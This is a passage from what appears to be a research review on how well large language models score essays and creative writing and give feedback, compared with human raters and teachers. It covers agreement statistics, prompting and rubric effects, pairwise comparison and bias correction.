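Persian is a useful test because models are trained on less Persian text than English. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) had two raters score 200 texts on themes such as love and despair, 100 written by people and 100 by GPT-3.5. They used intraclass correlations to compare the raters' average scores with those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

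| Texts and quality | Two human raters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raters | GPT-4o and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, originality | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Human, fluency | 0.42 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Human, flexibility | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Human, elaboration | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, originality | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5, fluency | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, flexibility | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
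| GPT-3.5, elaboration | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Tourajmehr and colleagues chose Claude as their judge. Claude averages 0.54 across the eight rows and GPT-4o averages 0.47, but the whole difference comes from one row, the fluency of the human texts, where fluency meant correct and natural Persian. Without that row, both models average about 0.57. On originality, GPT-4o did as well as Claude on the human texts and better on the GPT-3.5 texts. But GPT-4o also tended to score the GPT-3.5 texts higher than the human texts, which may be another case of self-preference.

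The follow-up study by Modarres and colleagues used seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five raters, who scored 200 texts from the same collection on a scale of 1 to 3. It reports how reliable the raters' average was, so the ceiling can be calculated rather than guessed.

| Quality | Average correlation, models and raters | Reliability of raters' average | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
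|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.395 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Fluency | 0.33 | 0.491 | 0.70 | 47% |
| Elaboration | 0.34 | 0.557 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Overall creativity | 0.27 | 0.489 | 0.70 | 38% |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.415 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.399 | 0.63 | 12% |

Originality had the highest correlation even though the raters agreed on it least, and correcting for their disagreement widens its lead. The models' scores matched the raters' far less closely on emotion and attractiveness (how well wording, rhythm and imagery worked together). Low agreement among the raters cannot explain this gap, since they agreed about as well on these two qualities as on originality. The ceilings are approximate because this measure of reliability also counts differences in how harshly the raters scored, which do not affect rankings.

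The result contrasts with the English stories, where elaboration came first. One reason may be that the Persian study defined an original text as one that avoided clichés and combined words in unexpected ways. A model trained on a lot of Persian text may recognize a cliché from a single sentence, whereas surprise in a story depends on what earlier events led the reader to expect.

The models' scores also depended on how the questions were worded. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.64 for originality (DeepSeek-V3) but only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration (Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

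### What may carry over to essays

A model can probably identify a cliché in an essay as well as in a Persian sentence, but it is less likely to detect that half the class used the same argument. Ocsai partly avoids this problem because it was trained on answers that show which uses for common objects are ordinary, but a teacher with a new assignment has no such set of answers.

A preference for detail may not carry over directly to essay scoring. On ASAP 2.0, models scored the longest essays lower than human raters did and the shortest ones higher, the opposite of what a simple reward for length would produce. The human raters gave a lot of credit for length, so a model could favor detail and still seem to undervalue it by comparison. No study here has tested whether added detail raises a model's score for an essay's originality.

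Self-preference would matter most in a class where some students write alone and others have a model polish their work. If a model scores polished work higher than a teacher would, students who write alone would be at a disadvantage even if their ideas were just as good. Human raters can also favor model-written work, as Park and Han's readers did with Korean essays, so the model's preference should be compared with the teacher's.

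The findings on context may be the hardest to apply to essay scoring. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues had 1,195 people and six models rate the creativity of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about matters such as the brand or how fashionable the product was. The sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average but the models' by only 0.01. Ignoring such details could be an advantage in scoring student writing, since an author's good reputation should not raise an essay's score. But other context should affect the score, such as what the class has read and discussed, and the experiment did not test whether models would use it.

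## Written feedback and the reasons given for a score

A model can write a useful comment on an essay and still give it the wrong score. Suppose a human rater gives an essay 5 out of 6, and a model gives it 3 but points out that the third paragraph has no evidence from the sources. If that is true, the student can use the comment even though the score is too low. Another model might match the human's score but tell the student only to "add more detail". A score has to match what qualified readers would give, while a comment has to be correct and identify something this student can work on next.

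Working out a score does not necessarily improve a model's comments either. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, describe a 2024 experiment in which Stahl and colleagues had the small model Mistral 7B comment on ASAP essays. Twelve people rated a sample of the comments and preferred those Mistral wrote without also giving a score.

### GPT-3.5 and 16 trained educators

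The best-known comparison of human and model feedback on school essays tested GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024) used 200 history essays by students in grades 6 to 12 in Southern California. The students had read four sources and argued why the Montgomery bus boycott or the Delano grape strike succeeded. Sixteen educators, 12 of whom had taught writing for more than 15 years, had already commented on the essays after three hours of training. They spent about 20 to 25 minutes on each essay, counting the training. GPT-3.5 received the assignment, the sources and instructions to give two or three pieces of specific, actionable feedback in a friendly tone.

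The research team then rated both sets of feedback from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. It is positive where the educators did better.

| Quality of the feedback | Educators | GPT-3.5 | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the criteria for this kind of essay | 3.40 | 3.64 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
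| Gives clear directions for improvement | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Puts the most important things first | 3.92 | 3.09 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The educators outperformed GPT-3.5 most in choosing what to comment on. An accurate comment can still be rated low on this, for example if it recommends answering a counterargument when the essay has no clear claim yet. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the educators at naming the criteria for a historical argument, such as claims and evidence.

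The gap also depended on how good the essay was:

| Essay quality | Accuracy, educators | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Priorities, educators | Priorities, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.75 | 4.42 | 4.44 | 2.98 |
| Average | 4.53 | 4.05 | 3.79 | 3.22 |
| High | 4.41 | 3.31 | 3.84 | 2.69 |

GPT-3.5's comments were least accurate on the best essays. The instructions may have contributed, because a model told to suggest improvements to every essay may invent faults in one that has few. But the educators had similar instructions, and their accuracy fell much less.

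In one essay, a student wrote that Rosa Parks had handed out flyers. The educator suggested checking the source, since Jo Ann Robinson had probably handed them out. GPT-3.5 had the same sources, but its feedback was that the student should explain what was on Parks's flyers. The Hechinger Report pointed out another case in which GPT-3.5's advice was to mention specific actions by civil rights organizations, although the essay already described some.

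The raters were not supposed to know who had written each comment, but they could often recognize GPT-3.5's feedback by its style. This could have raised or lowered its ratings. The educators also had far more time than a teacher with 120 students would, so the study compares GPT-3.5's feedback with unusually good human feedback.

### A consistent model and nine uneven assistants

In an August 2026 study of programming rather than essays, Chen and colleagues compared a newer model with people who had less training. Students explained in plain English what a short piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 of the 90 answers, so every answer received three human comments. OpenAI's o1 commented on all 90 in late 2024.

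The rubric gives 0 to 2 points for each of five criteria: the feedback acknowledges what the student got right, identifies an important mistake, gives guidance, avoids revealing the answer, and is written to the student in natural language. Three of the researchers scored every comment without knowing its source, and the final score on each criterion was the median of their three scores.

The model averaged 8.50 out of 10. The nine assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with a mean of 7.91, and two assistants averaged higher than the model. "Consistently good" in the title is based mainly on the share of comments that scored 8 or more, which was 79% for the model and 62% for the assistants. "Occasionally great" refers to the human comments that scored higher than the model's. Every assistant wrote some of these, and the best assistant wrote many.

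However, the contrast describes the assistants as a group. The best one was consistently great, averaging 9.63 over 30 comments and losing only 11 points in total. A comment that scores below 8 loses at least 3 points, so at most three of the 30 scored that low. At least 90% of this assistant's comments therefore reached 8, compared with 79% of the model's. Much of the unevenness came from differences between assistants, so the quality of the human feedback a student received depended heavily on who wrote it.

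Both sides received guidelines based on the five criteria, but the comparison slightly favored the model because the researchers finalized the rubric after the assistants had written their comments and before the model wrote its own. The result also may not apply to essays, which can succeed in many ways, whereas an explanation of code is right or wrong and the model received examples of correct answers.

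### What teachers and newer models comment on

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (September 2026) is the most detailed comparison of teachers' feedback on student writing with feedback from recent models. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues collected teachers' comments on 1,966 paragraphs from university courses in composition, English as a second language and fiction. Six models, including Gemini 2 Flash and Google's teaching model LearnLM, commented on the same paragraphs. The models received the whole essay, the assignment, the rubric, the draft stage and any earlier feedback. The researchers then sorted every comment by its main focus.

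The next table shows the percentage of comments with each focus in the composition course, for first, revised and final drafts in that order. It leaves out two rare categories.

| Focus of the comment | Teacher | Gemini 2 Flash | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment requirements | 29.3 / 17.2 / 6.5 | 10.2 / 14.3 / 7.1 | 2.2 / 10.2 / 5.1 |
| More detail or development | 23.8 / 7.5 / 1.1 | 53.3 / 65.3 / 47.5 | 11.0 / 33.6 / 14.1 |
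| Unclear passages | 8.3 / 13.4 / 3.2 | 9.4 / 8.6 / 11.1 | 46.9 / 30.3 / 42.4 |
| Mistakes | 10.7 / 23.8 / 3.2 | 27.1 / 11.8 / 34.3 | 39.8 / 25.4 / 38.4 |
| Praise | 26.9 / 38.1 / 84.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The teacher first addressed the assignment and the development of ideas, then mistakes in the revised draft, and mostly praised the final draft. At every stage, about half or more of Gemini's comments were requests for more detail. The labels exaggerate the absence of praise in Gemini's feedback because each comment has only one, so a comment like "Great details, but how do they fit together?" would not count as praise.

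Almousa and colleagues treat a statistically significant change between drafts as a sign that a model adapts. Mistral 24B comes closest to the teacher on this measure because three kinds of comment changed significantly at both steps. But the measure does not account for the direction of the change, and five of Mistral's six changes went the opposite way from the teacher's. For example, its comments on mistakes became less common in revised drafts, while the teacher's more than doubled. The variation in Mistral's comments is therefore poor evidence that it adapted as a teacher would.

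The teacher also commented differently on stronger and weaker students' work. In the composition course, 42% of comments to the higher-scoring half of students were praise, compared with 27% for the lower-scoring half, who received more reminders about the assignment. None of the models showed this pattern. One instructor taught both composition classes, so another teacher might distribute comments differently. The study did not test whether the comments were correct or helped students revise.

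A model's comments can differ from an instructor's and still be sound. Chen and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's feedback with instructors' feedback on 103 project proposals in a data science course. A human assessor approved 90% of GPT-4's comments on aspects the instructor had not mentioned.

Students' preferences vary too. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), 61% of respondents in an operating systems course liked a small model's feedback best, 24% a person's and 15% a large model's. In another course, all seven respondents preferred the feedback of the instructor, who had spent a lot of time tailoring it to each student.

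### Do models and human raters give the same reasons?

Feedback tells a student what to do next, while a rationale explains why an essay earned its score. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) examines rationales for the scores of 30 emails about climate change. US college students of Chinese wrote the emails in answer to an Advanced Placement exam question. Two certified raters scored them from 0 to 6, but only the first rater's rationales were available. That rater also prompted seven models to score the emails and explain their scores, using the official guidelines and scored examples.

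As in the measure of claim rarity described earlier, Hua and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, here with a program called Sentence-BERT. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the rater's list *x* and the model's list *y*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

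| Model | QWK with first rater | Average similarity, same score | Average similarity, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In Hua and colleagues' figures, six of the seven models gave reasons less similar to the rater's when the scores matched, although the paper concludes that matching scores consistently came with more similar reasons. The differences are mostly small, and Gemini 2.0's last figure comes from a single email. Similarity was lower when scores differed by two points, but such differences occurred only 14 times across four models. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but its reasons were less similar to the rater's than o1's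 were. So on these emails, close agreement on scores did not reliably come with similar reasons.

The method may also have missed real differences. Before comparing the rationales, the researchers removed all non-English characters, which would delete any Chinese words quoted from the emails as evidence. They also removed common function words using a standard list that normally includes "not", so "does not answer the question" and "does answer the question" would both become "answer question".

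The study does not report what the models and the rater disagreed about, such as whether one cited grammar and the other content. It found that the models' reasons varied more for low scores than for high ones, perhaps because a weak email can fail in many ways. The study has only one person's reasons, so we can't tell whether 0.45 or 0.60 is low, as two human raters' reasons might have been no more alike.

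### Praise, criticism and the model's own scores

To compare each model's comments with its own scores, Mathew and colleagues sorted the comments on each trait into praise and criticism.

Models often criticized essays they scored low and praised essays they scored high. The pattern was clearest on DREsS, the collection of learner essays. For a given trait, often more than 80% of the essays a model scored highest received mostly positive comments, and close to none received mostly negative ones. On ASAP set 1, the pattern was clear for content, organization and awareness of audience, but irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. Some of the irregularity may come from sorting the comments with a fixed list of terms for each trait.

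The match between the models' scores and their comments shows that the models were consistent, but not that their scores were right, because the comparison doesn't include the human scores. If a model gives a 2 to an essay that deserves a 5 and then criticizes its organization, the score and the comment still match. GPT-3.5's scores on set 1 barely agreed with the human scores, yet Mathew and colleagues report the same general pattern for all the GPT and Llama models. A teacher who checks a doubtful score by reading the model's explanation will therefore usually find that the explanation supports the score.

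Consistency also does not show that the stated reasons produced the score. Each part of a model's answer depends on the parts before it, so if the score comes first, the model may generate reasons to fit it. If the reasons come first, they can influence the score, but both may still depend on a factor missing from the reasons, such as the essay's length.

Researchers could test whether the reasons a model gives reflect how it scores. They could take essays that the model had scored 5, tell it in a new conversation that the score was 2, and ask for an explanation. If the model justified the false score just as confidently, its explanations would be poor evidence of how it scores. Researchers could also correct a fault the model had named in an essay and see whether the essay's score went up.

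### Feedback on ideas, voice and originality

Few studies rate feedback on ideas separately from feedback on structure or language. In the closest test, *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) made three faulty copies of each of 326 very short stories. They translated the first copy into German and back ten times, which damaged its wording. They deleted a sentence from the second and swapped two neighboring sentences in the third. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, commented on the stories, and people judged 1,920 of the comments. The table shows average ratings across all eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

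| Version of the story | Suggestions would improve it | Would fix its biggest problem | Would repair the planted damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.49 | – |
| Translated back and forth | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Two sentences swapped | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The models' suggestions repaired damaged wording more often than missing or misplaced events. This suggests that the models give weaker feedback on a story's logic than on its language, but the test did not damage both equally. Ten rounds of translation can damage every sentence, while a deletion removes only one and sometimes leaves a story that still makes sense. Suggestions were least useful for the original stories, much as GPT-3.5's comments were least accurate on the best history essays.

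GPT-4 did best at finding the main problem. Its suggestions were nearly always specific to the story (0.94) and usually would have improved it (0.83), but they were less likely to fix the biggest problem (0.76). People's comments mentioned spelling, grammar and coherence more often than the models' did, while the models more often suggested changing the style or adding or removing information.

Only one of the comparisons with teachers treats originality separately. Dai and colleagues compared whether GPT-4 and the instructors were positive or negative about five aspects of each project proposal, including novelty or creativity. Agreement, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 for whether the topic was suitable and below 0.60 for the other four aspects. Agreement on novelty was therefore weak, but so was agreement on the description of goals, the business benefits and overall clarity,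 so the result does not single out originality as the main difficulty.

The evidence on voice comes from users' opinions. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2025), participants often felt that a model's feedback had misread creative or emotionally nuanced writing, although it handled structure well. Twelve of the roughly 18 participants (67%) wanted more personal support. The study was small and included no teacher feedback for comparison, so it doesn't show that a teacher would have understood these writers better.

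### When a model grades the feedback

Rating feedback by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a model to do it. Chen and colleagues tested this by having o1 apply their rubric to all 360 comments. It rated its own comments higher than the human raters did and the assistants' comments lower, which fits the self-preference found in other tasks. The human raters' total scores had a QWK of 0.55 to 0.58 with one another, but only 0.31 to 0.41 with o1's. The model also rated two assistants about equally, although the human raters gave them averages of 9.63 and 7.03. Self-preference cannot explain that error, because people wrote both sets of comments.

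Using a model as judge is riskier when its scores also shape the feedback. *Closing the Loop* (Nair, Tan and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to comment on economics essays. Another model revised each essay using the comments, GPT-4 scored the revisions, and the small model learned to write comments that led to higher scores. GPT-4 also judged the teaching quality of the finished system's feedback. A bias in GPT-4 toward, for example, a certain style could therefore affect both the training and the test.

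Nair and colleagues considered GPT-4's essay scores reliable because their mean squared error against instructors' scores was only 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root of this is 0.29, more than a quarter of the scale. If the instructors' scores were spread evenly over the scale, giving every essay 0.5 would produce almost the same mean squared error, 0.083. The check is therefore weak support for using GPT-4 as the judge.

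Models can still help separate very good feedback from very bad. *FeedEval* (2026) describes a model-based filter that three education experts checked on 300 essays. For usefulness, the experts gave an average of 4.67 out of 5 to feedback the filter had rated highly and 1.30 to feedback it had rated poorly. It is harder to tell a good teacher's comments from a good model's, because the difference is much smaller.

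Researchers can also measure what students do with the feedback. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2024) with 459 tenth-graders learning English. Students who received comments from GPT-3.5 improved their essays slightly more than students who were only told to revise (Cohen's *d* of 0.19). On a new essay, the difference was 0.13 and not statistically significant. A program trained on expert ratings, not GPT-3.5, scored the essays. No group received comments from a teacher, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-3.5's feedback helped more than a teacher's would have.

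## Methods that bring model scores closer to human scores

A model's scores can differ from human scores in their average, their spread, and their ranking of the essays. Adjusting the average and spread cannot raise QWK above the correlation between the two sets of scores, so any further gain requires a better ranking. This limit matters most for originality, where a teacher mainly wants to know which essays are more original. The two remedies discussed earlier, averaging several models' marks and stretching them, improved the ranking little or not at all.

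### Prompts and rubrics

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi and colleagues built 27 prompts by varying three elements, each with three options. A prompt had either no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric. It also had either no information about past marks, the percentage of past assignments in each class, or those percentages plus a warning that models tend to bunch marks in the middle. Its instructions were to give a mark directly, to judge each criterion first, or to choose the degree class first. Three models marked the 153 assignments that the team had set aside for choosing prompts.

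The table shows the root mean square error in marks, so lower is better. In the first four rows, the model gave a mark directly.

| What the prompt added | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.68 | 9.84 | 9.34 |
| Full rubric | 10.93 | 11.86 | 9.20 |
| Percentages for each class | 10.55 | 8.72 | 9.35 |
| Percentages and warning | 10.85 | 9.05 | 9.38 |
| Best of the 27 prompts | 10.45 | 8.58 | 8.76 |

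Each model had a different best prompt, and none of the three included the full rubric. Averaged over the other prompt choices, the full rubric raised Gemini's mean absolute error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to Claude's or GPT-5.4's. The percentages reduced the error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. They did not help GPT-5.4, and lowered its marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 points on average.

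The warning about the middle of the scale did not improve any model's accuracy, and it made Claude's slightly worse. Average error is an imperfect test of the warning, because spreading marks out can raise the error even when it removes compression. But GPT-5.4's prompt in the main test included the warning, and its marks were still less spread out than staff marks at all three universities.

Even the best prompts left large errors. Human marks in the whole collection had a standard deviation of about 10, so giving every assignment the average mark would produce about the same error. Claude's best prompt did no better, partly because its marks were about 4 points too low on average. The ranking of the 27 prompts also changed from one university to another. Gemini did best without a rubric overall, but it did best with the full rubric at Cambridge, where only 27 assignments were available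 for this comparison.

Kucia and colleagues had more success with full rubrics on overall scores. On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric raised QWK for all five of their models, from 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.12 to 0.30 for gpt-oss-120b. The full rubric usually lowered agreement on the learner essays, where the models scored several traits. All five models did worse on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, two did worse, two did slightly better and one did not change. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, but did not test this.

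Applying the formula from the first section to Llama's QWK, bias and standard deviation on ASAP 2.0 gives an implied correlation with human scores of about 0.62 under the short prompt and 0.61 under the full rubric. The rubric made the model less harsh and widened the spread of its scores from 0.71 to 0.90 times the human spread, but the model ranked the essays no better. On the six ELLIPSE traits, the implied correlations also barely differ, averaging 0.51 with the short prompt and 0.50 with the full rubric, but here the rubric mainly made the model harsher.

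The difference between the two studies may come from the rubrics. The ASAP 2.0 rubric describes every possible score, while a university rubric describes degree classes that each cover ten marks or more. The models and the writing also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

Adding detail to a rubric can help a weaker model more than a stronger one. Kim and Jo (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, had GPT-4 expand the short rubric for ASAP set 7 using scored essays. GPT-3.5's average QWK over four traits rose from 0.26 to 0.45. GPT-4's stayed at 0.40 with one expanded version and reached 0.44 with another, a difference that was not statistically significant.

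Mathew and colleagues told six models the student's grade level. This partly tests whether models score learners harshly because they do not know who is writing. GPT-4.1's QWK changed by no more than 0.01 on any of three essay collections. Llama 2 had the largest gain, from 0.17 to 0.36 on ASAP set 7. The prompt did not mention the writer's first language, which may matter more for learners.

None of these experiments measured agreement on creativity. Cambridge's criteria do include originality, but the models gave only one overall mark.

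### Scored examples

Scored examples show a model how local raters use the scale and may also show what those raters value, so the examples could improve the average, spread and ranking of its scores. Yancey and colleagues found that GPT-4 needed scored examples to come close to established scoring systems on short essays by learners. Kim and Jo reported that GPT-4 still agreed less with human raters than the raters did with one another.

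Mathew and colleagues added two scored essays to their prompt. The table shows QWK without and with the examples.

| Model | ASAP set 1 | ASAP set 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.46 | 0.19 → 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.33 | 0.34 → 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.29 |
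| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.15 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.29 |

Mathew and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent. QWK rose in 17 of the 18 cases, by 0.12 on average, but the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, and no model came near the QWK of 0.72 between two human raters on the ASAP sets. Correlations also rose, by 0.07 on average, so the examples seem to have improved the ranking somewhat. On set 1, however, Llama 2's correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.45 while its QWK rose slightly, which means its scores moved closer to the human level but its ranking of the essays got worse.

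Results can also depend on which examples the prompt contains. Corsi and colleagues left examples out partly because earlier research on other tasks had found that reordering the examples could move a model's accuracy from near its best to near chance.

In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper from April 2026, GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, scored examples and a procedure for checking its consistency, it reached a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 with human raters. Kappa fell to −0.05 when the researchers took the context out of the prompts and removed human oversight. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the scored examples contributed.

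These studies did not score creativity. The closest evidence is an experiment by Laverghetta and colleagues, in which scored examples brought two models' originality ratings of short design solutions closer to experts' ratings. Essays are much longer, and an original essay can differ from other students' essays in many more ways.

### Choosing the better of two essays

Many people find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. In comparative judgment, a rater chooses the better essay in many pairs, and a program turns those choices into scores. In 2024, Kim and Jo used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the raters. For each pair, the model received both essays, the writing task and the rubric for one trait, and answered only "Essay A" or "Essay B".

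The program then gives each essay a strength λ, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}}{1+e^{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}}$$

Two equally strong essays each have a 50% chance of winning. The program looks for the strengths that make the actual choices most probable. Suppose a group of raters compares each pair of three essays ten times:

| Pair | Result | Share predicted by the fitted strengths |
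|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 6 of 10 | 62% |
| A and C | A wins 9 of 10 | 88% |
| B and C | B wins 8 of 10 | 82% |

Only differences between strengths matter, so we can set C at 0. The best fit then puts B at about 1.5 and A at about 2.0. The program then rescales these strengths linearly to run from 1 to 6. C becomes 1, A becomes 6, and B becomes 1 + 5 × 1.5/2.0 = 4.75, which rounds to 5.

The comparisons determine the ranking and the relative gaps between the essays, while the conversion to scores sets the average and the spread. The weakest essay in this example gets a 1 even if a human rater would have given all three a 4 or higher. The formula also has no finite best value for the strength of an essay that wins every comparison.

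Kim and Jo tested the method on narratives from ASAP sets 7 and 8, with 27 to 35 essays per trait. These are the QWK figures for GPT-4:

| Set and trait | Two human raters | GPT-4 with rubric | GPT-4 comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, ideas | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 7, organization | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 7, style | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 7, conventions | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 8, ideas and content | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
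| 8, organization | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8, voice | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 8, word choice | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 8, sentence fluency | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 8, conventions | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from set 7, where the average rose from 0.40 to 0.61. On set 8 it rose only from 0.73 to 0.74, and three of the six traits got slightly worse. GPT-4 already agreed with the human raters on set 8 about as well as they agreed with each other, so it had less room to improve.

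The comparison also favors the new method because its conversion spreads scores over the whole scale, which suits Kim and Jo's sample of roughly equal numbers of essays at each score level. They did not stretch the rubric scores in the same way. Because they report only QWK, we can't tell whether choosing between essays improved GPT-4's ranking or whether the conversion only corrected scores that were too low and too close together.

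Agreement rose further, to an average of 0.78, when scores could fall between whole points. These finer scores were averages of the human raters' scores. If agreement was also measured against those averages, part of the gain came from a more reliable human score.

The number of comparisons is another limit. A set of 30 essays has 435 possible pairs, and a set of 300 has 44,850. Kim and Jo kept their samples small for this reason and suggest comparing only the most informative pairs.

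They did not test originality. Comparison did not improve agreement on voice, the trait closest to nuance. In principle, comparison should suit scoring creativity, because judges in Amabile's method also rate works relative to one another. But a model given only two essays at a time still cannot identify which arguments are common in the class.

### Correcting scores with a small human-scored sample

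If a model scores every essay about one point too low, a school can add one point to each score, but it needs some human scores to measure the bias. Kucia and colleagues worked out how many essays it takes to show that a bias exists. They started with five essays, drew 10,000 random samples from them with replacement, and calculated the average bias in each sample. They repeated this with five more essays each time until the middle 95% of these averages excluded zero.

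For roughly normal errors, a simple formula gives a similar answer. If *b* is the bias and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps between model and human scores, the number of essays needed is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{b}\right)^2$$

With the short prompt on ASAP 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of −0.39, and its other figures imply an *s* of about 0.80. The formula gives 16 essays, and Kucia and colleagues found that 20 were enough. The full rubric reduced the bias to −0.05, for which the formula gives about 1,100 essays. Their method needed 515 in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

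Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely. Five essays were enough to detect Llama's harshness on grammar, but an estimate from five essays could easily be wrong by half a point because the gaps vary by about 0.63 points. Measuring the bias to within 0.1 points would take about 150 essays. Testing again after every five essays also makes a false detection more likely.

Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting bias this way but did not apply the correction. When Corsi and colleagues applied it, it improved Claude's marks, as described earlier, and reduced GPT-5.4's average error by about 0.37 marks. Gemini's marks, which had the least bias before correction, did not reliably improve.

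A constant cannot change the ranking, however. Suppose a human rater and a model score two essays for originality:

| Essay | Human score | Model score | Model score plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Adding one point to each of the model's scores raises its average from 3 to 4, the same as the human average. This removes the bias, but the model still gives B a higher score for originality.

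Neither team tested the correction on creativity, but results from the Italian project essays suggest that it would help little with it. The models that Gaggioli and colleagues tested had little bias on originality. Their larger problem was that they ranked the essays very differently from the human raters.

### Training on human scores

Training a model on human-scored essays can change how it ranks essays, because it learns which features go with high human scores. The gains in agreement on overall quality can be large. Kim and Jo cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, trained on human-scored ASAP essays, reached QWKs of 0.61 to 0.86 across the eight essay sets. GPT-4 with scored examples in its prompt reached 0.26 to 0.78 and did worse than the trained GPT-3.5 on every set.

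A model's QWK may rise because the model has learned a shortcut such as essay length, which on its own predicted human scores well on ASAP 2.0. A higher QWK therefore does not prove that the model has learned to assess writing quality better.

For creativity, the main evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, a different team from Kim and Jo. They trained six scoring models, including BERT and a later version of it called RoBERTa, on human creativity scores for school essays. They also trained the same models on labels that a program had produced without human scores, in five steps:

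1. A language model called Longformer turns each essay into a list of 768 numbers, which the program reduces to two.
2. The program sorts the essays into five clusters of similar essays.
3. It treats the largest cluster as conventional and gives those essays a 3.
4. It finds the two clusters whose word use differs most from the conventional one. It calls the more varied of these creative and the other non-creative.
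5. Creative essays near the center of their cluster get a 5 and those farther out get a 4. Essays in the non-creative cluster get a 1 or a 2.

The idea is that creative essays differ from the usual answer and from one another. The next table shows the average QWK of the six models after each kind of training.

| Essays | Trained on human scores | Trained on cluster labels |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP (library censorship) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
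| Korean essays | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.90 |

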